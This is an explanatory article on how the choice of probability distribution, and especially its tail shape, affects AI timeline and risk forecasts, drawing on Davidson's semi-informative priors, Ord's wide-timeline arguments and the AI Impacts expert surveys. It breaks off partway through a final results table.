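# How the choice of tail shape drives conclusions in AI timeline and risk estimates

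## What makes the tail of a distribution light or heavy?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. An AI risk estimate is a forecast of how much harm AI systems will cause. Researchers usually express both as probability distributions, which spread a total probability of 100% over all possible dates or amounts of harm. The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its middle. A timeline's left tail covers the earliest dates and its right tail the latest. The right tail of a risk estimate covers disasters.

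Forecasters usually state only two or three points of a distribution. Someone then draws a smooth curve through them, and readers use the curve to find probabilities the forecaster never stated. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving within ten. A Weibull curve and a lognormal curve, two standard formulas explained below, can both pass through those points. The chance of arrival within one year is 3.7% on the Weibull curve and 1.3% on the lognormal curve. The chance of a wait longer than fifty years is 0.5% on the Weibull curve and 5.9% on the lognormal curve.

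*How do you justify that distribution?* (Cook, 2012) lists the ways people justify choosing one curve over another. Some distributions follow from axioms. Others are supported by a theorem, such as the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities is roughly normal (bell-shaped). Often people pick a curve by intuition or for convenience and then find that it fits the data well enough, and sometimes they offer no justification at all. An intuitive choice is hard to check against data for an AI milestone, because the milestone happens only once and there are no earlier arrivals to compare with the tails.

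### Describing a waiting time

The terms statisticians use to study lifetimes also apply to arrival dates. Rodríguez (2018) introduces them in *Survival Analysis*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, using the ages at which American men die. Here, T denotes the age at death.

The survival function, S(t) = Pr(T > t), where T is age at death, is the share of men still alive at age t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The cumulative distribution function, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the share who have died by then. The density f(t) is the speed at which S(t) falls at age t, so a high density at 85 means many of the men born die at about 85. A quantile is the age by which a stated share have died, and the median is the 50% quantile. The mean is the average age at death, which equals the area under the curve of S(t).

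The hazard rate is the chance of dying in the next moment for a man who has lived to age t, per unit of time:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Density and hazard are easy to confuse. The density of male deaths at age 103 is tiny because few men live that long, but the hazard is very high because men who do reach 103 often die within the year. For an AI milestone, the density for 2040 is today's probability that it arrives that year, and the hazard is the probability that it arrives that year if it has not happened by the start of 2040.

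The hazard rate at every future date determines the entire distribution, since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from time 0 to t. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, S(t) = exp(−0.05t), the median wait is about 14 years and the mean wait is 20. The mean is higher because a minority of very long waits pulls it up, by an amount that depends on the right tail.

### Light tails, heavy tails and power laws

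The exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, is the boundary between light and heavy tails. A right tail is light if S(t) falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if S(t) falls more slowly than every exponential. Some authors reserve "heavy" for distributions with infinite variance, which is a narrower class.

A power-law tail is a heavy tail in which S(x) falls like x^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, for which S(x) = (m/x)^α above some minimum value m. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a mean of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is 1 in 400, compared with about 1 in 22,000 for an exponential distribution with the same mean. The chance of a value above 20 is 1 in 1,600 for the Pareto and about 1 in 485 million for the exponential. Doubling the threshold divides the Pareto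 probability by four, whether the threshold starts at 10, 1,000 or a million. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls this property scale invariance and notes that only Pareto distributions have it exactly.

The tail index also determines which averages are finite. The mean is the area under S(x), and the area under x^(−α) out to infinity is finite only if α is greater than 1. At α = 1, the area grows without limit, like the logarithm of the cut-off. The variance depends on the average of the squares, which is finite only if the area under x · x^(−α) is finite, so α must be greater than 2. In general, the average of X^n is finite exactly when n is less than α.

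| Tail index | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | finite | infinite |
| α > 2 | finite | finite |

When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of the data never settles, because occasional new records pull it upwards. Low values of α do occur in real data. A straight-line fit to the populations of large American cities gives α of about 1.02, just above the threshold of 1 at which the mean becomes infinite, though the fitting method is crude. Stock returns tend to have α between 2 and 4, so their variance is finite but their average fourth power is infinite.

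A tail can be heavy without being a power law. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, has a heavy tail, but its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. If the probability of exceeding a value is plotted against that value with both axes logarithmic, a Pareto tail is a straight line with slope −α. A lognormal with a large spread also looks nearly straight over a wide range, so data from that range may not be enough to distinguish the two, even when the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean.

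### The families

A family is a set of distributions that share a formula and differ only in their parameter values. Seven families recur in AI forecasts or in arguments about them. Most entries below follow Rodríguez (2001), *Parametric Survival Models*. The Pareto hazard comes from online course notes, *Chapter 2 Basic Quantities and Models*, and the inverse Gaussian hazard from Aalen and Gjessing (2001), *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

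| Family | S(t) | Right tail | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | light (the border case) | constant at λ |
| Gamma, shape k | no simple formula | light | rises towards λ if k > 1, falls towards λ if k < 1 |
| Weibull, shape p | exp(−(λt)^p) | light if p ≥ 1; heavy, but no power law, if p < 1 | rises if p > 1, falls towards 0 if p < 1 |
| Lognormal, spread σ | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | heavy, but lighter than any power law | rises to a peak, then falls towards 0 |
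| Log-logistic, shape p | 1 / (1 + (λt)^p) | power law with α = p | rises then falls towards 0 if p > 1; only falls if p ≤ 1 |
| Pareto, minimum m | (m/t)^α for t ≥ m | power law | falls as α/t |
| Inverse Gaussian | no simple formula | light | rises to a peak, then falls to a positive constant |

The last two columns are closely linked. If the hazard stays above some positive floor, S(t) shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each year and the tail is light, whereas a hazard that falls to zero makes the tail heavy. A forecaster who gives an arrival date a heavy late tail is therefore claiming that, after a long enough wait without the event, its chance in any given year becomes negligible.

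The middle of a distribution can reveal little about its tail, as the lognormal and the inverse Gaussian show. Both have a single hump and a longer right side, and in both the hazard rises and then declines. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly fluctuating process takes to reach a barrier it is drifting towards. Its hazard levels off above zero, rather than falling towards zero as the lognormal's does. Its density therefore falls exponentially, and *InverseGaussianDistribution*, a page of Wolfram's software documentation, classes its tails as "thin".

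A hazard can fall even when nothing is getting safer or slower. Aalen and Gjessing show that Norwegian divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then decline somewhat. The decline may occur because couples who survive a crisis grow closer. It may also reflect selection, since the most fragile marriages end first and leave those that were sturdier all along. The same ambiguity arises for a forecaster who is unsure how hard a milestone is. Each year that passes without the milestone is evidence for the harder possibilities, so the forecaster's hazard can fall even if progress is steady.

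All seven families also assume that the event happens eventually. Aalen and Gjessing describe an alternative in which the drift towards the barrier varies from case to case and may point away from it. Some cases then never reach the barrier, and S(t) levels off above zero. A forecast for an AI milestone that might never arrive needs a separate probability for that outcome, which none of the formulas in the table includes.

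The labels "light" and "heavy" describe only the right tail, and a distribution with a heavier right tail does not necessarily give a higher probability of early arrival. In the opening example, the Weibull curve has a light right tail because its shape parameter is about 1.27, yet it gives nearly three times the lognormal's probability of arrival within a year.

### One large jump or many moderate ones

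Tail weight also affects how large totals come about. Wierman imagines asking 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet and the followers to 1,025,000, both surprisingly large. The total height is probably large because many students are a little over six feet tall, and the follower total is probably large because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the "conspiracy principle" and the second the "catastrophe principle", which is also known as the principle of a single big jump.

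A sum of two terms shows why. Suppose two independent quantities, each from the exponential distribution with mean 1, add up to 10. The density of the split into x and 10 − x is e^(−x) times e^(−(10−x)), which is e^(−10) for every x, so all splits are equally likely. If each quantity's density falls faster than an exponential, like e^(−x²), an even split is most likely. If it falls more slowly, the most likely splits are lopsided, with one term near 10 and the other small.

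The difference grows as totals become more extreme. When two exponential terms with mean 1 add up to more than 20, one of them exceeds 20 by itself in only about 10% of cases. For two Pareto terms with the same mean and α = 2, the figure is about 90%.

In general form, for n independent terms with the same distribution, the property reads:

Pr(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ n · Pr(X₁ > t) for large t

The right-hand side is also approximately the probability that the largest term alone exceeds t. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) therefore describes the tail of the sum as the same as the tail of its largest term. Distributions that obey this rule are called subexponential, and they include all the heavy-tailed families in the table. The idea extends to running totals. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks with heavy-tailed steps, treats it as a "folklore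 fact" that such a walk reaches a very high maximum essentially through one very large step.

The formula assumes independent terms, and the 2018 paper warns that strong correlations require a new formulation. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) points out that authors disagree about exactly what the principle covers, and proves that one version of it can hold for some light-tailed variables as well as heavy-tailed ones.

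For AI, the terms of the sum might be separate innovations that add up to a gain in capability, or separate incidents that add up to a year's harm. If their tail is light, a very large total probably comes from an unusual number of fairly large contributions. If the tail is heavy, contributions can stay small for years until one exceeds everything before it, so an average over those earlier years is a poor estimate of the long-run average.

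### Family, spread and trend

Critics who say a forecast has "the wrong tail" may be objecting to its distribution family, the spread chosen within that family, or the trend the forecaster extrapolated. Each problem needs a different correction, and the choice of family often matters least.

A distribution's spread can affect the probability of a long wait more than its family does. Lognormal distributions are all heavy-tailed, but for those with a median of ten years, the chance of waiting more than fifty years depends strongly on σ, the parameter that sets their width. It is 0.06% with σ = 0.5, 5.4% with σ = 1 and 14% with σ = 1.5. An exponential distribution with the same median is light-tailed, yet it gives a 3.1% chance, about fifty times that of the narrowest lognormal. Because its tail is heavy, the narrowest lognormal must eventually give the higher probability, but it does so only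 after about 470 years, when both probabilities are below one in a hundred trillion. "Heavy" describes how a tail behaves in the limit, which may be far beyond the range of a forecast for this century.

The shape of the trend is a different sort of choice, because it involves no probability at all. Many AI forecasts take some measure of capability, extend its past growth, and read off when it will cross a threshold. Suppose that the measure must still double ten times and that the next doubling will take six months. If every doubling takes equally long, the threshold is five years away. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about 3.3 years away, and if each takes 10% more, about eight. The whole forecast has moved, median included, and there is not yet a tail in sight. (The vocabulary does not help here. An exponential trend is a quantity that grows by a constant percentage,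 and it has nothing to do with whether anyone's uncertainty about a date follows an exponential distribution.)

A forecaster's uncertainty about which trend will hold also affects the tail. Averaging over fast, steady and slowing growth produces a wide distribution of dates, and its late tail may come almost entirely from the slowing cases. Replacing a lognormal with a gamma somewhere in the calculation would then have little effect, but changing the probability of a slowdown could have a large one.

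## How far apart can two arrival forecasts with the same median be?

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 90% chance of arriving within 30. The lognormal, log-logistic and Weibull families each have two parameters, so each has exactly one curve that passes through both points. For the log-logistic, a median of 10 years gives the survival function S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/10)^p). S(30) must equal 0.1, so 3^p = 9 and p = 2. The same procedure gives a spread σ of about 0.86 for the lognormal and a shape p of about 1.09 for the Weibull.

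| | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 1 year | 0.4% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Most likely moment of arrival | 4.8 years | 5.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 10th percentile | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90th percentile | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 99th percentile | 73 years | 99 years | 57 years |
| Mean | 14.4 years | 15.7 years | 13.5 years |

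The curves are nearly the same between the two stated points. For instance, the chance of a wait longer than 20 years is 21%, 20% and 23% under the three curves. The 99th percentiles differ by less than a factor of two, and the means by about two years. The curves differ most at the early end, where the Weibull's probability of arrival within a year is fifteen times the lognormal's.

People often argue about families in terms of the late tail, for example because they want to leave room for a wait of a century. In a two-parameter family, that choice also fixes the early tail. The lognormal and log-logistic curves are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of arrival within a tenth of the median time equals the chance of arrival after more than ten times the median. A forecaster who picks the log-logistic because it leaves a 1% chance of waiting more than 100 years has also put a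 1% chance on arrival within the next year. Families with similar late tails can still have different early tails. An inverse Gaussian curve through the same two points has its 99th percentile at about 67 years, close to the lognormal's 73, but its chance of arrival within a year is only about 0.02%, a twentieth of the lognormal's.

Forecasters sometimes notice such side effects. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online discussion where people posted their distributions, a commenter objected that one curve put more probability on the immediate future than on any later period of equal length, even though the commenter thought there was plenty of evidence against arrival that soon. Every exponential curve favors the immediate future in this way, because its density is highest at the start.

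Asking the forecaster for a third point, such as the 10th percentile, would separate the Weibull from the lognormal and the log-logistic, but it wouldn't separate those two from each other because both have a 10th percentile of 3.3 years. Only a question about a rarer outcome could distinguish them, and people have little practice at judging whether a chance is 0.4% or 1%.

### Processes that produce each family

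One way to choose a family is to ask what process would generate the wait. If the hazard is constant, the wait is exponential, and a median of 10 years puts the 90th percentile at 33 years, because survival must halve 3.3 times to reach 10%. The forecaster in the example said 30, which is slightly too early for a constant hazard. The forecast implies a cumulative hazard of 0.69 at 10 years and 2.30 at 30. That is more than three times as much hazard in three times as many years, so the hazard must rise at some point.

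In the Weibull family, the hazard changes as a power of time, and with p = 1.09 it rises very slowly. A gamma distribution with a whole-number shape k describes a project with k steps that must be finished in sequence, each with the same constant hazard. Early completion is unlikely because every step would have to go quickly.

A lognormal wait arises when independent factors multiply. The wait might be the amount of work remaining, divided by the work done each year, multiplied by an allowance for delays. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the central limit theorem applies to that sum if it has many terms. Three lognormal factors, each typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, would produce the σ of 0.86 in the example. However, a forecast with three or four factors has few terms, and the theorem is least reliable in the tails. The theorem therefore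 supports a lognormal shape in the middle of the distribution much better than it supports a probability of 0.4% for the first year.

In an AI forecast, the inverse Gaussian's drifting process would be a capability climbing towards a threshold. The first-year probability is tiny because the capability would have to cover nearly the whole distance by luck to arrive that early. This is reasonable if people can measure the distance to the threshold. For a milestone that might need one unforeseen idea, a hazard that is already substantial may be more realistic. Choosing between a thin and a thick early tail therefore partly means choosing between two views of how AI research works, and forecasters cannot make that choice from the median and 90th percentile.

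### How an unknown hazard becomes a power law

A forecaster may believe that the hazard is constant without knowing how large it is. Call the unknown hazard λ and describe the uncertainty about it with a gamma distribution:

g(λ) = θ^k λ^(k−1) e^(−θλ) / Γ(k)

Here k is the shape, θ is a number of years that sets the scale, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average hazard is k/θ. For any particular λ, the chance of waiting longer than t is e^(−λt). The forecaster's overall chance is the average of this over all values of λ:

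S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = (θ^k / Γ(k)) ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−(θ+t)λ) dλ

The integral on the right runs from zero to infinity and equals Γ(k)/(θ+t)^k, so the gamma functions cancel:

S(t) = (θ / (θ + t))^k

When t is much larger than θ, this falls like t^(−k), a power law with tail index α = k. The average has a heavy tail even though each possible value of λ gives a light exponential one, because after a long wait almost all the surviving probability comes from cases in which λ was very small from the start.

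With k = 1 and θ = 10 years, S(t) is 10/(10 + t). The median is still 10 years, but the 90th percentile is 90 years and the mean is infinite. With k = 2 and the same median, the 90th percentile is 52 years and the mean is 24 years. As k grows with the median fixed, the forecaster becomes surer of the hazard and the curve approaches the exponential, whose 90th percentile is 33 years. No member of this family has a 90th percentile as low as the 30 years in the running example.

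In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) of the research group Epoch AI work through the same integral for events such as earthquakes. If n events have occurred in T years, their basic formula for the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−n), which is the result above with θ = T and k = n. For something that has never happened, they add one imaginary past event and get 1/(1 + t/T). They warn that this does poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

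The gamma distribution is convenient here but not essential. In *The Lindy Effect*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) starts from a hazard that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and also obtains a tail with α = 1. The tail depends on the shape of the uncertainty near zero. If the forecaster is certain that the hazard exceeds some positive floor, however low, the tail eventually becomes exponential. The power law therefore depends on the probability that the milestone is close to impossible, and decades without an arrival provide only limited evidence about that probability.

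The tail can stay heavy even when the hazard rises. Ord shows that if the hazard grows as t^β and only its scale is unknown, the tail is a power law with α = β + 1. The log-logistic curve in the running example arises this way when the cumulative hazard is ct², so that the yearly chance of arrival grows in proportion to time, and the unknown c has an exponential distribution with density 100e^(−100c). Averaging over c gives S(t) = 100/(100 + t²) = 1/(1 + (t/10)²). If the hazard grows exponentially, the heavy tail disappears even when the scale is uncertain. So someone who thinks that exponentially growing investment raises the yearly chance of success in the same proportion has no reason to expect a power law while that growth lasts.

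### What another year of waiting does to the forecast

Families also differ in how the median remaining wait changes as time passes without the milestone arriving. The next table shows this wait after various periods. It adds an exponential curve and the unknown constant hazard curve with k = 1, both with a median of 10 years.

| Years already waited | Weibull | Exponential | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Unknown hazard, k = 1 |
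|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 30 | 8.2 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 40 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 10 | 21 | 42 | 110 |

Under the exponential, a forecaster who expected a ten-year wait still expects to wait ten more years after a century without the milestone. Under the Weibull, the remaining wait seems to get slightly shorter over time. If the hazard is unknown, each year of waiting is evidence that the hazard is low and adds a full year to the median remaining wait.

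The lognormal and log-logistic columns fall before they rise. The log-logistic hazard peaks at 10% a year after exactly ten years, so someone using that curve expects a shorter remaining wait during the first decade and a much longer one later. Waiting makes a heavy-tailed forecast recede only once the forecaster has reached the tail, which may take decades.

The Lindy effect, named after a New York delicatessen, is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* shows that this effect implies a power-law distribution of lifetimes, as well as following from one.

 

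The 2024 paper, on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, assumes that expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple of present age and derives a power law whose tail index, α, depends on that multiple. If the mean remaining life always equals the present age, α is 2, but if the median does, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. Ord points out that people who say something will probably last as long again as it already has need to decide whether they are talking about the mean or the median.

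### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough application of this reasoning to AI. Davidson asked when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems are. Instead, he imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived.

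The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. The probability that n trials all fail is 1/(n + 1), so this is the unknown-hazard curve with k = 1 in yearly steps, and its mean waiting time is infinite.

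Davidson objects to the early end of this curve. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. These probabilities also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

To temper the rule, Davidson replaced the uniform distribution with a more flexible one that has two settings. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast that chance falls as failures accumulate. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

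1 / (N + n/v)

In the notation of the gamma derivation, v corresponds to k and vN to θ. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson kept v = 1 for most of his report and raised N to about 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000.

Those values of N came from comparisons with other kinds of achievement. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had pursued successfully. Their median completion time was 75 years, and Davidson allowed for the bias in looking only at successes. Another comparison was with notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. The data on conjectures are better, but conjectures resemble AGI less. Davidson describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

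With N = 300, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Across the plausible range of N, the 2036 figure ranges from 1.5% to 8.9%. The tempering therefore cut Laplace's 20% to about a fifth of its value, but it left the tail index at 1, so the mean is still infinite.

The tail index v has little effect on the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%, but lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%. A constant known hazard of 1 in 300, which has a light tail, gives 5.2%. The choice of family matters more when N is 100: the light-tailed version gives 15% and Davidson's gives 8.9%.

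Davidson argues more generally that another family, with its inputs chosen in the same way, would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. In one test, a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave much lower probabilities at first but came within a factor of two after a few decades. Davidson calls the argument inconclusive. He also acknowledges that, as in the three-curve example, a user can set at most two of three quantities (the starting probability, its initial rate of decline and its decline in the tail), because the total probability must be 100%.

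The definition of a trial had a larger effect. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. These definitions gave central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 of 8% and 15%, compared with 4% for calendar years, because both inputs were growing fast. They can also put substantial probability on very late dates. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays level, each further 1% increase in total years of work takes longer than the last, and the model gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years.

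The final estimate averages over the three kinds of trial and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, places the median after 2100.

Forecasts have since moved a long way from these numbers. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Ord, describes how the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, and calls it debatable whether current systems already count as AGI. Davidson's calendar-year model could not have produced this shift, because counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures only lowers its yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, whatever AI systems learned to do in those years. Davidson presented the result as a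 starting point to revise with more specific evidence, and that evidence is now far stronger than the starting point. Davidson's recent work deals with such specifics. Forethought's staff page *Tom Davidson* lists a September 2026 article on how far data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

### What a long project is worth

Some projects are useful only if transformative AI has not yet arrived when they finish. If such a project takes L years and would then be worth V, its expected value is V × S(L), where the survival function S(L) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived within L years.

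In the three-curve example, a five-year project keeps 79% of its value under the lognormal, 80% under the log-logistic and 72% under the Weibull. For a twenty-year project, the figures are 21%, 20% and 23%. Few people know a project's value well enough for such differences to change their plans. The choice of family starts to matter at fifty years. A project that long would need 26 times the value of an immediate one to be equally worthwhile under the log-logistic, 33 times under the lognormal and 56 times under the Weibull.

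The value of preparing for very early arrival depends more on the choice of curve. An emergency measure that helps only if AI arrives within a year is worth fifteen times as much under the Weibull as under the lognormal. Someone who fits a curve to a median and a 90th percentile and uses it to set spending on such measures is relying on the part of the curve that those two numbers constrain least.

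Ord applies this kind of reasoning to careers and funding. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord argues that everyone should hold a similarly wide distribution, because well-informed experts disagree and nobody has good grounds for dismissing most of them. Many of those experts have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a prominent advocate of short timelines, has an 80% interval that extends past 2050.

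None of the three families in the running example can reproduce Ord's numbers. Counting from 2026, his 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are 3, 12 and 100 years. A lognormal fitted to the median and 90th percentile gives a 20% chance of arrival within three years, and a Weibull gives 27%, but Ord's figure is 10%. A lognormal fitted to the 10th percentile and median has its 90th percentile at 48 years. Storing this forecast as a median and one other percentile, then filling in the rest with a standard curve, would therefore at least double the chance of arrival within three years or at least halve the 90th percentile.

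Ord draws two practical conclusions from the wide distribution. The first is that society should hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little of this, while specialists in AI risk may already do more than enough. The second is that those specialists probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. For example, Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, took 17 years to grow past 10,000 members after Ord helped found it in 2009.

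The essay gives the example of a book that has its effect about five years after the author starts writing. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A ten-year project keeps a little more than half, since his median forecast for its arrival is 12 years away. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a discount of this size often leaves the ranking unchanged. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

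Work on AI safety is also likely to be more neglected now than later, which calls for an adjustment beyond the discount. It raises the value of doing the work immediately, and Ord says this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. If AI arrives late, plans built around today's politics might be useless, because by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different balance of power over computer chips and much stronger public feeling about AI.

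Some critics accept the wide distribution but still think most people should plan for short timelines. They argue that effort achieves more if AI arrives soon, because the danger is greater and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. They also expect work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and think the reverse is less often true. This seems right for a technical method that engineers can adapt to later systems, but less so for a campaign built around a particular government or company.

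The critics' probabilities also differ from Ord's. One critic puts a 50% chance on AI research being fully automated within five years. If that milestone were the deadline, a five-year project would keep half its value. The milestone differs slightly from Ord's and could come earlier, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

A simple calculation separates the two disagreements. Suppose effort does g times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does otherwise. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the early and late cases deserve equal weight when g is 4. With a 50% chance, they deserve equal weight when g is 1, and the early case deserves 80% of the weight when g is 4. The three curves in the running example put the five-year probability between 20% and 28%, so switching families lowers the break-even value of g only from 4 to about 2.6. Estimates of g are little more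 than guesses, and they can also favour the late case. One critic grants that work on improving the long-run future, as opposed to averting catastrophe, might achieve more if AI arrives later.

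## Did the choice of curve change the results of expert surveys?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. The research group AI Impacts has published results for three editions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 respondents for the first edition, in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 for the third, in 2023. Respondents give only three points for each milestone, so the published curves depend on the distribution family the survey team chose. An analyst has since repeated the 2023 calculation with other families, providing a rare direct test of how much that choice matters.

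A random half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team fits a gamma curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The pooled chance for 2047, for example, is the mean of the respondents' fitted chances for 2047.

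Two milestones cover all human work. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that they can do the same for every occupation. In 2023, the pooled curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

### Three points and a two-parameter curve

A gamma curve has two parameters, like the curves in the previous section, so a respondent's 50% and 90% dates determine the whole curve, including its 10% date.

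A gamma curve drawn through two of the three survey answers sometimes comes close to the third. The median answers for machine intelligence were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve through the last two has its 10% point at 5.5 years. But if someone answers 5, 20 and 200 years, perhaps because they see a real chance that the field stalls, a gamma curve through the last two has its 10% point at about two months. Any gamma curve fitted to that person's answers must therefore miss at least one of them.

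*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that some curves fitted to the 2023 data were very far from respondents' actual answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%, which put the odds off by a factor of 777. An error that large would turn a 50% chance into more than 99.8%.

The fitting rule makes such errors more likely. The survey team chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Under that rule, fitting a stated 90% as 99.98% counts about as much as fitting a stated 50% as 60%, although the first error turns a serious doubt into near certainty. When the gamma curve could not fit all three points, it often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

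Adamczewski prefers a rule called log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, the loss is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Log loss penalises a move from 90% to 99.98% more than 25 times as heavily as a move from 50% to 60%. Most of the squared-error fits were close to those from log loss, but he informally estimated that squared error fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly.

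### Replacing the gamma

Adamczewski refitted the survey answers with Weibull curves and with the generalised gamma, which has a third parameter but, as far as he could tell, still cannot match every set of three points. He also used his own interpolation-based curves, which pass through all three points exactly. The pooled result barely changed in any of these tests. Changing the fitting rule had hardly any effect either, and none of his many other variations showed a dramatic effect from the choice of curve family.

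He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable. The fitting errors lean to one side in several cases, but usually about 80% of them are close to zero. He says he still does not fully understand why the effect on the pooled curve is so small, and that he has not prioritized a more rigorous analysis.

Errors in individual fits probably have little effect on the pooled result partly because the survey team averages probabilities, not odds. The 777-fold error is a difference of only ten percentage points. If the worst 15% of fits were all wrong by ten points, in the same direction and at the same date, the pooled probability would move by 1.5 points. The pooled curve for tasks rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, so 1.5 points corresponds to a shift of a year or two. In practice, the errors fall at different dates and partly cancel.

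Disagreement between respondents is also much larger than the fitting errors. With tasks and occupations combined, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The shape of the pooled curve comes mostly from the dates respondents gave, and much less from how the analyst fitted a curve to each person's three points.

### What did move the result

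The form of the question had a far larger effect than the choice of curve. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years put the 50% date for machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given fixed periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier editions of the survey showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

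The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. It is hard to justify, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs. Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

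Readers get a very different impression depending on which of the two dates they see. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

The method of pooling respondents' answers also affected the results. Adamczewski used the median instead of the survey team's mean, and he combined the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table compares his preferred curve with his reproduction of the original method, which gives 2110 for occupations rather than the published 2116.

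| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
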